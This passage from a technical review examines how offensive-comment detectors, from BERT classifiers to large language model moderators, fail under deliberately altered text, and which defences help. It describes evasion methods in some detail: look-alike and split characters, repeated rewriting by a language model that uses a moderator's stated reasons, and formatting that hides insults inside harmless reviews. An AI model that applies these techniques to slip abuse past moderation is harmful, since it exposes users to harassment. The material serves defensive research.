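It is also doubtful that the classifier could learn a better set of weights. The paper gives a single learning rate of 0.00001, and with the AdamW training method each step moves a weight by roughly that amount at most. The two datasets contain about 186,000 training comments, or about 5,800 steps per pass in batches of 32, and Yu and colleagues trained for one to five passes. If the layer weights used the same learning rate, they could have moved by at most about 0.06 in one pass and 0.3 in five.

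If the layers' scores started at 0 and shifted by 0.3 in either direction, the most favoured layer would have less than twice the weight of the least favoured. The softmax-weighted scheme was therefore probably close to the plain mean. Yet its average under attack was 0.7 points higher with clean pre-training and 1.3 points higher with noisy pre-training. If the two schemes are almost the same, these differences may be largely due to chance.

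### How much of the gain could be chance

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, because the starting values of the new layers and the order of the comments are random. The paper's experiments section lists the hyperparameters but not the number of runs, random seeds or standard deviations, so each published score may come from a single run.

A later Korean study, *PHISH in MESH* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), indicates how much scores are likely to vary between training runs. They used the same two datasets and, judging by their citations, the same two BERT models, and trained each model ten times per dataset. Their attack replaced letters in up to 30% of the syllables that had a similar-sounding alternative. For the two plain BERT models under attack, the standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 points on K-HATERS and from 0.5 to 3.5 on KoLD, and was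 largest under the heaviest attack.

If the standard deviation of single runs is s, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 × s. With s = 0.7, that is about 1.0, and a gain of 2.72 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If s is 3.5, it is 4.9, and chance could easily produce the same gain. K-HATERS makes up more than four fifths of the combined data used by Yu and colleagues, so 0.7 is probably the better estimate, though they altered up to 90% of the words. DeBERTaV3's gain of 0.15 points is too small to distinguish from chance in either case.

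Yu and colleagues tried four pooling schemes on three models and highlight first plus last for one BERT model and maximum pooling for the other. They say maximum pooling works because it selects prominent features, which a model trained on noisy text has already learned to recognise. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result. Choosing a scheme in advance and testing it on new data would provide stronger evidence.

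#### Alterations that ignore the defence

The alterations in these tests were fixed, so the results don't show how the schemes withstand someone who tries several versions of a comment.

An attacker who knew about first-plus-last pooling could try padding the text with harmless words. The first layer's [CLS] vector is close to a weighted average of the tokens, so these words might dilute the extra score that the pooling adds. The Korean alterations add no whole harmless words, so the test did not cover padding. An adaptive test would combine padding with a disguised insult and let the attacker search for the version with the lowest score.

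All the results are also for Korean. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the schemes would be easy to add to models for other languages. Because Korean is written in syllable blocks, the alterations affect the tokeniser in an unusual way, so results on English text with swapped letters could be better or worse.

#### A different use of the layers

Kim and colleagues cite the pooling schemes but leave them out of their comparison. They argue that methods that use only the written text may fail when a respelling distorts its meaning, and propose giving the encoder the sounds of the words as well. A program first converts the comment into a sequence of sounds. In their seq-MESH design, every layer has an extra attention step in which the text tokens take in information from that sequence. Unlike pooling, this step can supply information that the text tokeniser has lost.

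The unknown tokens show why this might help. When 30% of the vulnerable syllables in K-HATERS were altered, [UNK] became about 45 times as common in the text input of the BERT with clean pre-training, but less than three times as common in the sequence of sounds. For the BERT trained on online comments, it became only about nine times as common in the text input.

The next table compares the plain models with seq-MESH, using the strongest attack, which replaces two letters in each affected syllable.

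| F1, plain → seq-MESH (Kim and colleagues) | Unaltered | 30% of vulnerable syllables altered |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean pre-training, K-HATERS | 73.8 → 78.9 | 66.3 → 69.6 |
| BERT, clean pre-training, KoLD | 75.1 → 79.5 | 56.6 → 70.9 |
| BERT, noisy pre-training, K-HATERS | 76.2 → 80.8 | 70.6 → 71.6 |
| BERT, noisy pre-training, KoLD | 77.5 → 81.4 | 69.2 → 72.7 |

In three of the four rows, seq-MESH gains less under attack than on unaltered text. Kim and colleagues attribute the gains on unaltered text to respellings that real users had written themselves. But the additional attention step also makes the model larger, and they did not test a model of the same size without the sounds.

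Their other design, dir-MESH, comes closer to such a control because it replaces the usual attention step instead of adding one. Under the same attack on KoLD, it gains 12.3 points for the BERT with clean pre-training and 3.2 for the other BERT. On K-HATERS, the gains are only 1.3 and 0.5 points. The sounds seem to help most where the plain model fails badly.

In the Korean benchmark from *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, training a multilingual model on disguised comments instead of plain ones raised its F1 on disguised text from 53.66 to 89.57. This gain of 36 points isn't directly comparable with the 2.7 that Yu and colleagues gained from pooling, because the texts and models differ and the Korean benchmark's model had seen the same kinds of disguise in training. The benchmark's main experiments also don't compare pooling schemes. Still, the result suggests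 that training data matters far more than the choice of layers to combine.

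## Large language models as detectors of altered text

The classifiers described so far end in a layer trained on labelled comments. General-purpose language models instead classify text by predicting the next token. They can often interpret misspellings and slang that mislead smaller classifiers. In tests from 2026, however, alterations that left the text readable to people caused even leading models to miss much of the abuse.

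### How a next token becomes a verdict

Suppose the input ends with "Is this comment offensive? Answer yes or no." The model computes a vector h at the last position, multiplies it by a learned vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σₖ exp(u_k · h)

If the detector compares only "yes" and "no", its score is

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_yes − u_no) · h))

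This is the formula of a BERT-type classifier, with the difference between two token vectors replacing the trained weights w. If "yes" has a value of 2.1 and "no" a value of 0.7, the difference is 1.4 and the score is 0.80, as for the muppet comment earlier. The vector h has the same role as [CLS] but is at the end of the input. In most large language models, a token can use information only from the tokens before it, so only the last position can use the whole input.

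A large language model's weights come from general training on text. The operator's policy is part of the input, so rewording the policy changes h. Operators can also fine-tune a language model for moderation, as Meta did with Llama Guard and Google did with ShieldGemma.

A language model can also restore a comment's altered words and then classify the comment itself, without a separate classifier. If it first transcribes "mupp3t" as "muppet", it predicts its verdict from text that includes the ordinary token. Any mistakes in the restoration also become part of that text.

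Many hosted services return only the written answer. If such a service always picks the most likely token, the threshold is fixed at the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. An operator who wants to catch more abuse then has to reword the policy.

Large language models have seen a lot of misspelled text, which helps them guess a strange word from its context, but they still receive text as a list of token numbers. A reader can see that カロ, two Japanese katakana letters, looks like the Chinese character 加 ("add"), but the token numbers don't encode this resemblance. The model can connect the two only if its training text contained similar substitutions or if the context leaves few alternatives.

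### Chinese characters altered by shape

ToxiCloakCN, a Chinese dataset from 2024, disguises offensive posts by replacing words with sound-alikes and emojis. Wang and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that models can fail on posts people still understand, but note that it does not separate changes to the decisive words from changes to the rest. Their own benchmark, SinoGlyphBench, makes that separation. It replaces 加, for example, with either its two Chinese parts, 力口, or the look-alike カロ.

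The benchmark has 980 texts from three Chinese datasets. Each text has one of four labels: hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (any other attack), benign or context-dependent. Hostile and abusive texts count as harmful. The twelve models labelled the texts before and after alteration, producing 176,916 pairs of labels.

The average increase of 6.1 percentage points in missed harmful texts, reported earlier, covers both light and heavy alterations. When Wang and colleagues altered every character for which they had a substitute, misses rose by 12.5 points and only 68.3% of the models' correct classifications stayed correct. That share was 77.3% when only the decisive words changed and 81.6% when only the other words changed.

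The models differed widely. The table shows results for eight of the twelve models on the smaller, balanced set of 157 texts, with every available character altered and a prompt that didn't mention disguises.

| Correct verdicts kept (Wang and colleagues) | Split characters | Look-alikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% |
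| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Each model got only about 100 of the 157 unaltered texts right, so one text moves these figures by about a point, far less than the gap between the top and bottom rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same token-based input as the others and lost almost nothing on split characters, so a model that works from tokens can still read such text.

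#### Where the verdicts go wrong

The models had to write out the visible text, then the intended message, a short interpretation and finally a label. Wang and colleagues recorded the first stage that went wrong. The first error was in the transcription in 24.8% of cases, in the intended message in 12.0% and in the label in 32.8%. The models got every stage right in the remaining 30.4%.

The errors in the last stage are hard to attribute to the alterations, because the models agreed with the reference label on only about half of the unaltered texts (calculated from the results for each label). Agreement was lowest on context-dependent texts (6%) and abusive ones (30%). Some of these disagreements are harmless in practice, because a model that labels an abusive text as hostile still flags it.

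Models can also label an altered text correctly without fully decoding it. They labelled about 45% of the altered texts correctly but passed every check on only 30%, so roughly a third of the correct labels followed a faulty transcription or restoration. In the algospeak tests, GPT-4o-mini likewise flagged misinformation whose code words it couldn't restore.

Alteration also reduced the models' accuracy on benign texts, from 89.4% to 78.3%. About half of this drop came from the models labelling more of these texts as harmful, the kind of error that gets harmless posts removed.

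### Giving the model a picture of the text

If the problem is that tokens don't preserve the shapes of characters, the obvious remedy is to show the model an image of the text. Wang and colleagues rendered the same texts in black type on a white background and gave the images to the ten models that accept them. The table shows results averaged across models, again with every available character altered.

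| Correct verdicts kept (Wang and colleagues) | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| Split characters | 77.8% | 70.2% |
| Split characters, prompt warns of disguises | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| Look-alikes from other scripts | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Look-alikes, prompt warns of disguises | 70.8% | 76.3% |

Presenting the text as an image helps with look-alike characters, which were chosen for their appearance, but hurts with split characters. A split character looks wrong in an image too, because its parts appear side by side as separate characters. As text, those parts are at least Chinese tokens that are common in the model's training data.

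The text column includes two models that took no images. If these were the two from DeepSeek, leaving them out changes the first and third text figures only slightly, to 76.5% and 67.0%, so the pattern doesn't depend on which models were included.

Submitting a comment as a picture can also make the verdict depend on the font. In a side test of the two Intern models, with a warning in the prompt, switching from a plain font to one with serifs lowered the share of verdicts that stayed the same on look-alikes from 76.5% to 63.3%. An operator could submit each comment as both text and a picture and flag it if either gets a harmful label, but this would double the work and raise more false alarms.

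Warning the model in the prompt about deliberate disguises takes less effort, but it raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same after alteration by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, averaged over light and heavy alterations. Some models gained much more, such as GPT-5.5, which rose from 66.7% to 76.8% on text fully altered with look-alike characters. For the Intern models, the warning alone worked better on altered text input than a prompt that also gave examples of altered characters.

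### Rewriting until the moderator gives way

SinoGlyphBench applies fixed alterations, but a user whose post disappears can try again. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built *EvoHarmBench* around such repeated attempts. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms and that users later reported. About a fifth are abusive, and the rest are pornography, spam, gambling or fraud, and advertising that lures people elsewhere.

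Researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. In each of twelve rounds, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the posts in each group, compared the results with the originals, and revised its approach based on which rewrites the moderator had blocked and why. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator passed it and DeepSeek rated its harmful meaning at least 3 out of 5 for recognisability.

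| Share missed (Jian and colleagues) | Collected posts, all categories | After 12 rounds, all categories | After 12 rounds, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
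| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The first column is partly favorable to language models. The seven models caught about 62% of these posts, all of which had got past a platform's own moderation.

The 80.3% includes posts that the models missed before any rewriting. Even if all of these also counted as successes at the end, rewriting got about 68% of the initially caught posts past the models (41.9 of 61.6 percentage points). Abuse was the hardest category to disguise. This fits with how hard it is to replace an insult without losing the offence, though the miss rates on the collected posts are not broken down by category.

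#### How much depends on the rewriter

The attack's success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the moderator. When Jian and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3-32B as the rewriter, the rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0% to 39.9%. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts without any rewriting, so Qwen's rewriting added almost nothing. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the rate was 12.3%, mainly because the model refused, wrote harmless versions or returned warnings. On abuse alone, the rates were 48.3% with DeepSeek, 24.0% with Qwen and 1.2% with GPT-5.5.

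The rewriter also received the moderator's written reasons for its verdicts, whereas a real user usually learns only that a post was removed. Rewrites prepared against one model and reused unchanged against another evaded detection in 49% to 55% of cases. This was 14 to 21 percentage points above the second model's miss rate on the collected posts. Rewriting directly against the same three models had raised the miss rate by 36 to 41 points.

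Human judges read 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, to test whether people would understand them. They found the harmful meaning in 84% of those the automatic rating had counted as successes and in 77% of those it had rejected, so the rating is poor at distinguishing rewrites that people understand from those they don't.

Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound because the rating rejects many rewrites whose meaning people still recognise. However, they deliberately included many rejected rewrites in the check, whereas accepted rewrites far outnumber rejected ones in the main test. If the check's percentages hold in the main test, between 67% and 82% of the posts evaded detection with their meaning intact. The reported 80.3% is near the top of that range.

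The moderators were instructed to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that this instruction can't explain the rise in misses after rewriting, since it was the same for both versions. But it should affect rewrites more than originals, because rewriting makes the evidence less explicit. A stricter instruction might catch more rewrites but also cause more false alarms, which the benchmark does not measure.

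#### Small models and fine-tuning

Attacks succeeded about 91% of the time against three smaller models, which did worse than any of the seven above. Jian and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the three on 5,000 platform posts, half of them harmful, to answer only "yes" or "no". The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, stayed about the same for Qwen3-8B (91.2% and 91.4%) and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The standard deviation across repeated runs was less than one percentage point, so the changes for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be real but make little practical difference.

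### Layout that people see and text models don't

Both Chinese benchmarks change the words or characters. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) left most words intact and changed how they looked on the screen. Their attack scatters the words of a short harmful sentence through a harmless review and formats them to stand out to a reader.

Yang and colleagues first tested which formats people could read. In one round, 120 participants compared pairs of texts in 108 formats. In another, 250 participants each read 21 texts in the formats that had done best, said whether they had found anything harmful, and typed out what they found. Average recognition was 80% after a manual check of the answers. The researchers kept the ten formats with recognition rates of at least 80%, the highest of which was 92%.

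The participants knew that they were looking for harmful language, so someone scrolling past would probably notice less. In two separate surveys that contained only harmless text, people reported harmful content in about 3% of cases, so they weren't answering yes to everything.

Yang and colleagues then tested thirteen moderation systems, including Perspective, commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, and general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows how many insults some of them caught when the attacker had one attempt and used the best format.

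| Share of insults caught (Yang and colleagues) | Plain sentence | Formatted, hidden in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 0% |
| Perspective | 62% | 2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45% | 0% |

The paper's main figures, over 86% recognition by readers and detection below 1%, apply to an attacker who has three attempts and needs only one to get through. When the attacker had one attempt, Azure still detected as many as 17% of the texts in a category.

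#### Why the systems fail

According to Yang and colleagues, the systems fail because readers follow emphasis and position on the screen, while a moderation system mostly works on a sequence of tokens in which these cues are weak or missing. The harmless words also dilute the harmful ones. In a plot of text embeddings, the texts moved from the toxic cluster towards the harmless one as Yang and colleagues kept more of the review. This is the padding problem from the discussion of pooling, except that formatting lets people ignore the padding.

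Much of the effect comes from the words of the review. Mixing the harmful sentence into a review without formatting got about 70% of texts past Perspective, and the best format raised this to 99%. Highlighting can't change the words that a text-only service receives, so the extra evasion probably comes from where the words were placed or how the formatting was encoded.

The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because participants saw the formatted page while the systems received only its text. Someone who read the same words in order, without any emphasis, might not find the insult either. The result therefore shows that the systems lack the necessary input, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would understand that input. GPT-4o and the Gemini models accept images, but Yang and colleagues tested them as text moderators. The natural next test would be to give them a screenshot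 of the post. The rendered texts in SinoGlyphBench don't show whether the models would then find the insult, because those texts contained no colour or emphasis.

#### Defences

Yang and colleagues measured only one defence, which was moving the threshold of services that return a score, such as Perspective and Azure. Even the best setting gave little protection, and aggressive changes greatly reduced accuracy on a balanced set of harmful and harmless texts.

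They also discuss other defences, without giving figures for them. A platform could strip the formatting before it checks or publishes a post, but capital letters would remain, and about 80% of readers recognised the harmful sentence in one format that used only capitals. They argue that special instructions in the prompt depend too much on their wording and don't generalise. They favour building the formatting rules into the model or fine-tuning a detector on formatted examples.

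### Compared with smaller classifiers

Yang and colleagues also ran three older attacks on the same kind of harmful sentences, which allows a rough comparison between language models and a smaller classifier. With DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack also used in HateBench, Perspective missed 32% of the sentences, GPT-4o 9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 5%. Most of this gap already existed on the unaltered sentences, of which Perspective missed 6% to 38% depending on the category, GPT-4o up to 11% and Gemini up to 8%. It is therefore unclear whether misspelling harmed the larger models any less. ShieldGemma 2B, also a language model, missed 62% of the misspelled sentences.

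The advantage disappeared under the typographic attack. Four public classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa caught 60% to 69% of the plain sentences and 15% to 20% of the formatted texts after one attempt. Most of the other systems caught less than 5%. The four classifiers faced a different set of formatted texts, so the figures don't show that these classifiers are more robust, but the figures give no reason to expect a language model to do better.

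False alarm rates are harder to compare. Of the three studies, only SinoGlyphBench measured how often models flag harmless texts altered in the same way as harmful ones, and it included no fine-tuned encoder. People often use bold type and highlighting in ordinary posts, so a detector that reacted to formatting alone would flag many harmless posts.

Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 70 times as much per token as the base version of BERT. If the larger model also processes a 300-token policy with each 10-token comment, the ratio rises to more than 2,000. The policy is the same every time, so storing the results of processing it avoids most of that increase. Generating a written explanation before the verdict adds more computation, because the model produces it one token at a time.

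An operator can save money by having a small classifier handle the clear comments and sending only the uncertain ones to the large model. But the small classifier confidently scores a well-disguised offensive comment as harmless, so the large model never receives it.

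## Training classifiers to withstand altered text

A small classifier often scores a disguised insult as harmless because its training data contained nothing similar. Adversarial training adds altered texts to that data, with the labels of the originals. Pre-training on noisy comments also exposes an encoder to some odd spelling, but adversarial training goes further because it trains the classifier on the correct label for each altered text. Layer-wise pooling, by contrast, needs no altered text.

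### Training on the worst alteration

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to make its loss L small on the training texts. For an offensive text, the usual loss is −log(score), which is 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 3.0 for a score of 0.05. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst alteration of each text:

min over θ of Σᵢ max L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ), where x′ ranges over A(xᵢ)

Here f_θ is the classifier, yᵢ is the label of text xᵢ, and A(xᵢ) is the set of alterations allowed in training. The inner maximum is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimum trains the classifier to resist it. Changing the weights may change which alteration is worst, so training has to repeat the search.

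Adding random misspellings to the training data trains the classifier to reduce its average loss over the allowed alterations rather than its maximum loss. Suppose nine of ten allowed alterations leave an offensive comment's score at 0.9 and the tenth lowers it to 0.05. The average loss is 0.4, but the maximum is 3.0. Random misspelling produces the tenth alteration only one time in ten, however badly the classifier handles it, while an attacker needs only that alteration.

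With images, a training program can find an alteration that causes errors with little computation, because the gradient gives the direction in which to shift each pixel. The same calculation works for a comment's word vectors, but the shifted vectors usually lie between words and match no actual text. The program therefore has to search or sample among actual texts. If each word in a ten-word comment can stay the same or be replaced by any of 20 substitutes, the comment has 21¹⁰ versions, about 17 trillion. A greedy search needs at most about 210 queries per comment but can miss the version that most affects the classifier. For 10,000 such comments, it would need up to about two million queries in every pass through the training data.

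Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tested two training shortcuts on a BERT classifier that detects rumours. The first uses the gradient to alter the word vectors in a single step. It lowered the success rate of the most damaging of four attacks only from 75% to 72%. The second runs existing attacks and adds the resulting texts to the training data. It lowered the rate from 75% to 63%, which still would not stop a user who can try several versions of a text.

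The set A(x) should contain only alterations that leave the text offensive. If the program can replace "clueless" with "cheerful", it will probably do so, because few changes lower the score more. The classifier then learns to flag a friendly remark.

### Word substitutions in cyberbullying data

Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022) tried a less demanding approach in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, adding altered texts without checking whether they fooled a classifier. Their training set combined five English collections, with 4,789 bullying texts and 72,243 others. They used a surrogate classifier, trained on a sixth collection, to find the words whose deletion lowered its score most, usually one to three per text. They then used language models to replace these words, producing up to five altered versions of each bullying text.

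A BERT classifier caught 54% of the unaltered bullying texts but only 36% to 44% of those in which language models had replaced words. Emmery and colleagues then trained the classifier for two more passes on the original and altered texts together. Including the altered texts from the start of training brought no benefit.

The table compares two sources of training substitutes, BERT and HateBERT. EDA is an older program that swaps in dictionary synonyms and makes random edits. BART is another language model.

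| Results in % (Emmery and colleagues) | No altered texts in training | BERT substitutes in training | HateBERT substitutes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, texts altered with EDA | 49.8 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Recall, texts altered with BERT | 39.0 | 58.5 | 51.8 |
| Recall, texts altered with BART | 37.8 | 57.8 | 52.0 |
| F1, unaltered texts | 56.3 | 53.8 | 56.2 |

Emmery and colleagues name BERT's substitutes as the most effective, but HateBERT's seem to offer a better trade-off. Averaged over the alterations that each classifier had not trained on, BERT's substitutes raised recall by 16 points and HateBERT's by 13 (calculated from the separate results). On unaltered text, BERT's substitutes lowered F1 by 2.5 points, while HateBERT's barely lowered it. The paper reports that BERT's substitutes lowered F1 by 2.5 to 3.0 points on every collection, but its results range from a loss of 4.0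 points on the largest to a gain of 3.0 on YouTube comments.

Some of the gain in recall may come from the classifier flagging more texts of every kind, because only the bullying texts received altered versions, which raised their share of the training data from 6% to 28%. This can't explain the whole gain, because EDA added about as many texts with a different result. Training on EDA's random edits raised recall by 27 points on texts altered with EDA, but changed it by less than 4 points on texts with substitutes chosen by BERT, HateBERT or BART.

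Some of the added texts also have doubtful labels. One altered version of an insult calls its target "a silly baby" and keeps the label "bullying". In another bullying text, "I don't get why people like u", one of BERT's versions changes "like" to "hate", which reverses the insult but keeps the label. Emmery and colleagues found that substitutes that were more varied and less faithful to the original gave better protection, and argue that faithfulness matters little if robustness is the only goal. But a platform also needs to avoid flagging harmless messages, and a classifier that learns to treat "silly baby" as bullying will flag friends who tease each other.

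### People as the search program

A program that swaps words can make only the changes its rules allow. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) instead had trained annotators write texts to fool a hate speech classifier. The researchers retrained the classifier on these texts, and the annotators then tried to fool the new version. Four rounds produced about 40,000 texts, and the later classifiers were harder to fool. Harmless texts wrongly flagged as hateful also counted as fooling the classifier, so it could not succeed by flagging more texts.

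Kirk and colleagues applied the method to emojis, and nearly all the improvement came from the first retraining. Trained annotators are expensive, and the texts they write expose the weaknesses of only one model. Some later projects have therefore used language models to write the evasive texts, as was done for the CITA defence model. Others collect text that people have already written, such as the disguised spellings found online that make up NoisyHate, a 2025 dataset.

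### ContiGuard: learning new alterations without forgetting old ones

A network trained only on the newest alterations can lose its ability to recognise earlier ones, which is known as forgetting. *ContiGuard* describes a system that learns alterations one kind at a time. Its designers used their own dataset, DynEscape, which has 2,584 training texts for each of nine kinds of alteration. Seven kinds change letters or words, for example by inserting symbols, masking letters with asterisks or using abbreviations. The other two add either unrelated harmless words or an invented self-introduction by an expert before the text.

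A BERT classifier fine-tuned on one kind of altered text did well on that kind but often did no better than guessing on the others. Training on EDA's edits also transferred poorly in the cyberbullying tests.

To make different disguises look more alike, the system first asks GPT-4o-mini for a note on what the comment may mean and which clues suggest toxicity. BERT turns the comment and the note into vectors x and a, which the system combines:

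f = (x + w·a) / (1 + w)

A small network computes w, a number between 0 and 1, from the differences between the two vectors. If w is 0.5, the note gets a third of the weight. The note never gets more than half, so a poor one can't completely override the comment.

Two extra losses act on the individual values in the combined vector. One trains the classifier to give the correct label even after all the values change sign, which should make it rely less on the vector's exact direction. The other identifies values that raise or lower the results for "toxic" and "non-toxic" together, and trains the classifier to treat them as uninformative. The paper's formula applies this check to the probabilities of the two classes, but these sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other equally, and no value would ever qualify. The step can work only if the program uses the scores before they are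 converted into probabilities.

To limit forgetting, the system keeps a few representative texts of each earlier kind and trains on them again. It also penalises the new model for representing these texts differently from the old model.

The table shows accuracy after training on all nine kinds, averaged over four training orders. Half the texts are toxic, so guessing would score about 50%. GEM, the best of the earlier continual-learning methods in the comparison, blocks weight changes that conflict with earlier training.

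| System (*ContiGuard*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, one kind after another, no protection | 78.3% |
| GEM | 81.0% |
| BERT, all nine kinds together | 85.9% |
| Full ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without the two extra losses | 85.7% |
| ContiGuard without the stored texts | 84.7% |

The notes contribute 4.5 points, more than any other part of ContiGuard. The competing methods had no such notes, so ContiGuard's narrow lead over joint training is weak evidence of how well it avoids forgetting. Without the notes, it is 4 points behind joint training and 1 point ahead of GEM. The notes probably reduce forgetting as well, because a plain-English note about an insult is much the same whether the writer used asterisks or look-alike letters to disguise it.

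GPT-4o-mini by itself labelled 85.8% of the ordinary texts correctly but only 69.5% of the altered ones. It therefore seems more useful for helping a trained classifier than for classifying texts by itself, at least on these texts. The comparison favours ContiGuard because it had trained on all nine kinds of alteration.

NoisyHate is a better guide to ordinary use because people wrote its alterations. The best earlier detector scored 67.2% on it, and GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1%. ContiGuard scored higher than both, even without the notes, when it processed about 220 texts per second. It also did better on NoisyHate after training on 20% to 60% of DynEscape than after training on the full dataset. Its designers suggest that DynEscape's alterations are more extreme than those people normally write. If so, training on more artificial alterations can make a classifier slightly worse at handling the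 ones people write.

### Rewording on the defender's side

Chai and colleagues use rewording as a defence. For each incoming text, a Llama model writes several versions with the same meaning. The classifier scores the text and all its rewrites, and the system averages the scores to decide whether to flag it. If a disguised insult scores 0.2 but nine plainer rewrites average 0.7, the overall score is 0.65 and the system flags the comment.

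They support this with a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)·δ²)

N is the number of rewrites, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between the scores' expected value and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the probability is at least 90% with nine rewrites.

The bound assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and that the errors are independent. But all the rewrites come from one model. If that model softens the insult every time, extra rewrites only repeat the mistake. This is a risk because most of the paraphrases in HateBench were no longer hateful. The bound explains why averaging can help but does not guarantee that it will.

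#### The full system

The complete detector, ARHOCD, scores the original text and ten rewrites with five transformer classifiers, then weights the resulting 55 scores. The starting weights are higher for versions on which the classifiers agree, and for classifiers whose scores vary little from one version to another. A small network adjusts these weights using labelled examples.

Consistency is an imperfect sign of accuracy, because a classifier that gives every version of an insult a score of 0.1 is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Chai and colleagues assume that the five classifiers have about the same average score. That makes such an error less likely, but it is still possible on a particular comment.

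The system's adversarial training alternates between the classifiers and the weighting network, with separate sets of original and altered texts for each. If they shared the same texts, the network would set its weights using the classifiers' results on examples they had already learned, and would weight the classifiers too heavily.

#### Four attacks

The tests used three datasets: hate speech, posts from a white supremacist forum, and 6,425 tweets about news events labelled as rumours or not. The main results are for the rumour dataset, so they are indirect evidence about offensive language.

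The four attacks are DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack from HateBench; TFAdjusted, which replaces words with synonyms; TREPAT, which uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text; and ExplainDrive, which alters the most influential words in several ways. The table shows selected results from the first experiment, which compared the averaging method with thirteen earlier defences.

| Attack success rate, % (Chai and colleagues) | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
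|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| BERT, language model cleans the text first | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| BERT, average over rewrites | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Five classifiers, average over rewrites | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Rewriting the text before classification helped far more than adversarial training. With a single classifier, averaging over several rewrites was only slightly better than an earlier method that uses a language model to clean the text, and worse against TREPAT.

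#### Which parts matter

In the second experiment, Chai and colleagues trained the full system on texts altered with the first three attacks. They then tested it on those attacks and on ExplainDrive, which they had left out of training. The accuracies below also include texts that the system had misclassified before any alteration.

| Accuracy after attack (Chai and colleagues) | Known attacks | New attack |
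|---|---|---|
| Full ARHOCD | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training for the classifiers only | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| No adversarial training | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Fixed weights | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa alone instead of five classifiers | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Combining five classifiers helps most, especially against the new attack, ExplainDrive. Adversarial training adds almost 4 points in both cases, while the elaborate weighting adds about 1. The training helped almost as much against ExplainDrive, which is encouraging, but that attack also changes individual words, so it may resemble the attacks used in training.

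To make the comparison demanding, Chai and colleagues gave the competing defences the same five classifiers and, where needed, a way to generate and combine several versions of a text. The new attack succeeded against ARHOCD in 13.2% of cases and against the best strengthened competitor in 15.1%. The novel parts of ARHOCD's design therefore reduce the attack's success rate by about 2 percentage points compared with simpler combinations of the same components.

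Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the detector, but this second experiment tested every system on texts altered in advance. An adaptive attacker would instead test comments against the complete ARHOCD system, looking for an insult that Llama weakens when it rewrites the comment.

### Proving that no alteration works

Even a thorough attack can miss an alteration that would have succeeded. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no alteration within a set limit can change the classifier's decision. One method repeatedly classifies a comment of n words with all but k randomly chosen words hidden, then takes the majority decision.

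Let p be the share of choices in which the classifier flags the comment. If an attacker replaces r words, the verdict can change only for choices that include at least one of them. The share of such choices is

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. If p − Δ is greater than 1/2, replacing any r words with anything at all leaves the majority verdict unchanged.

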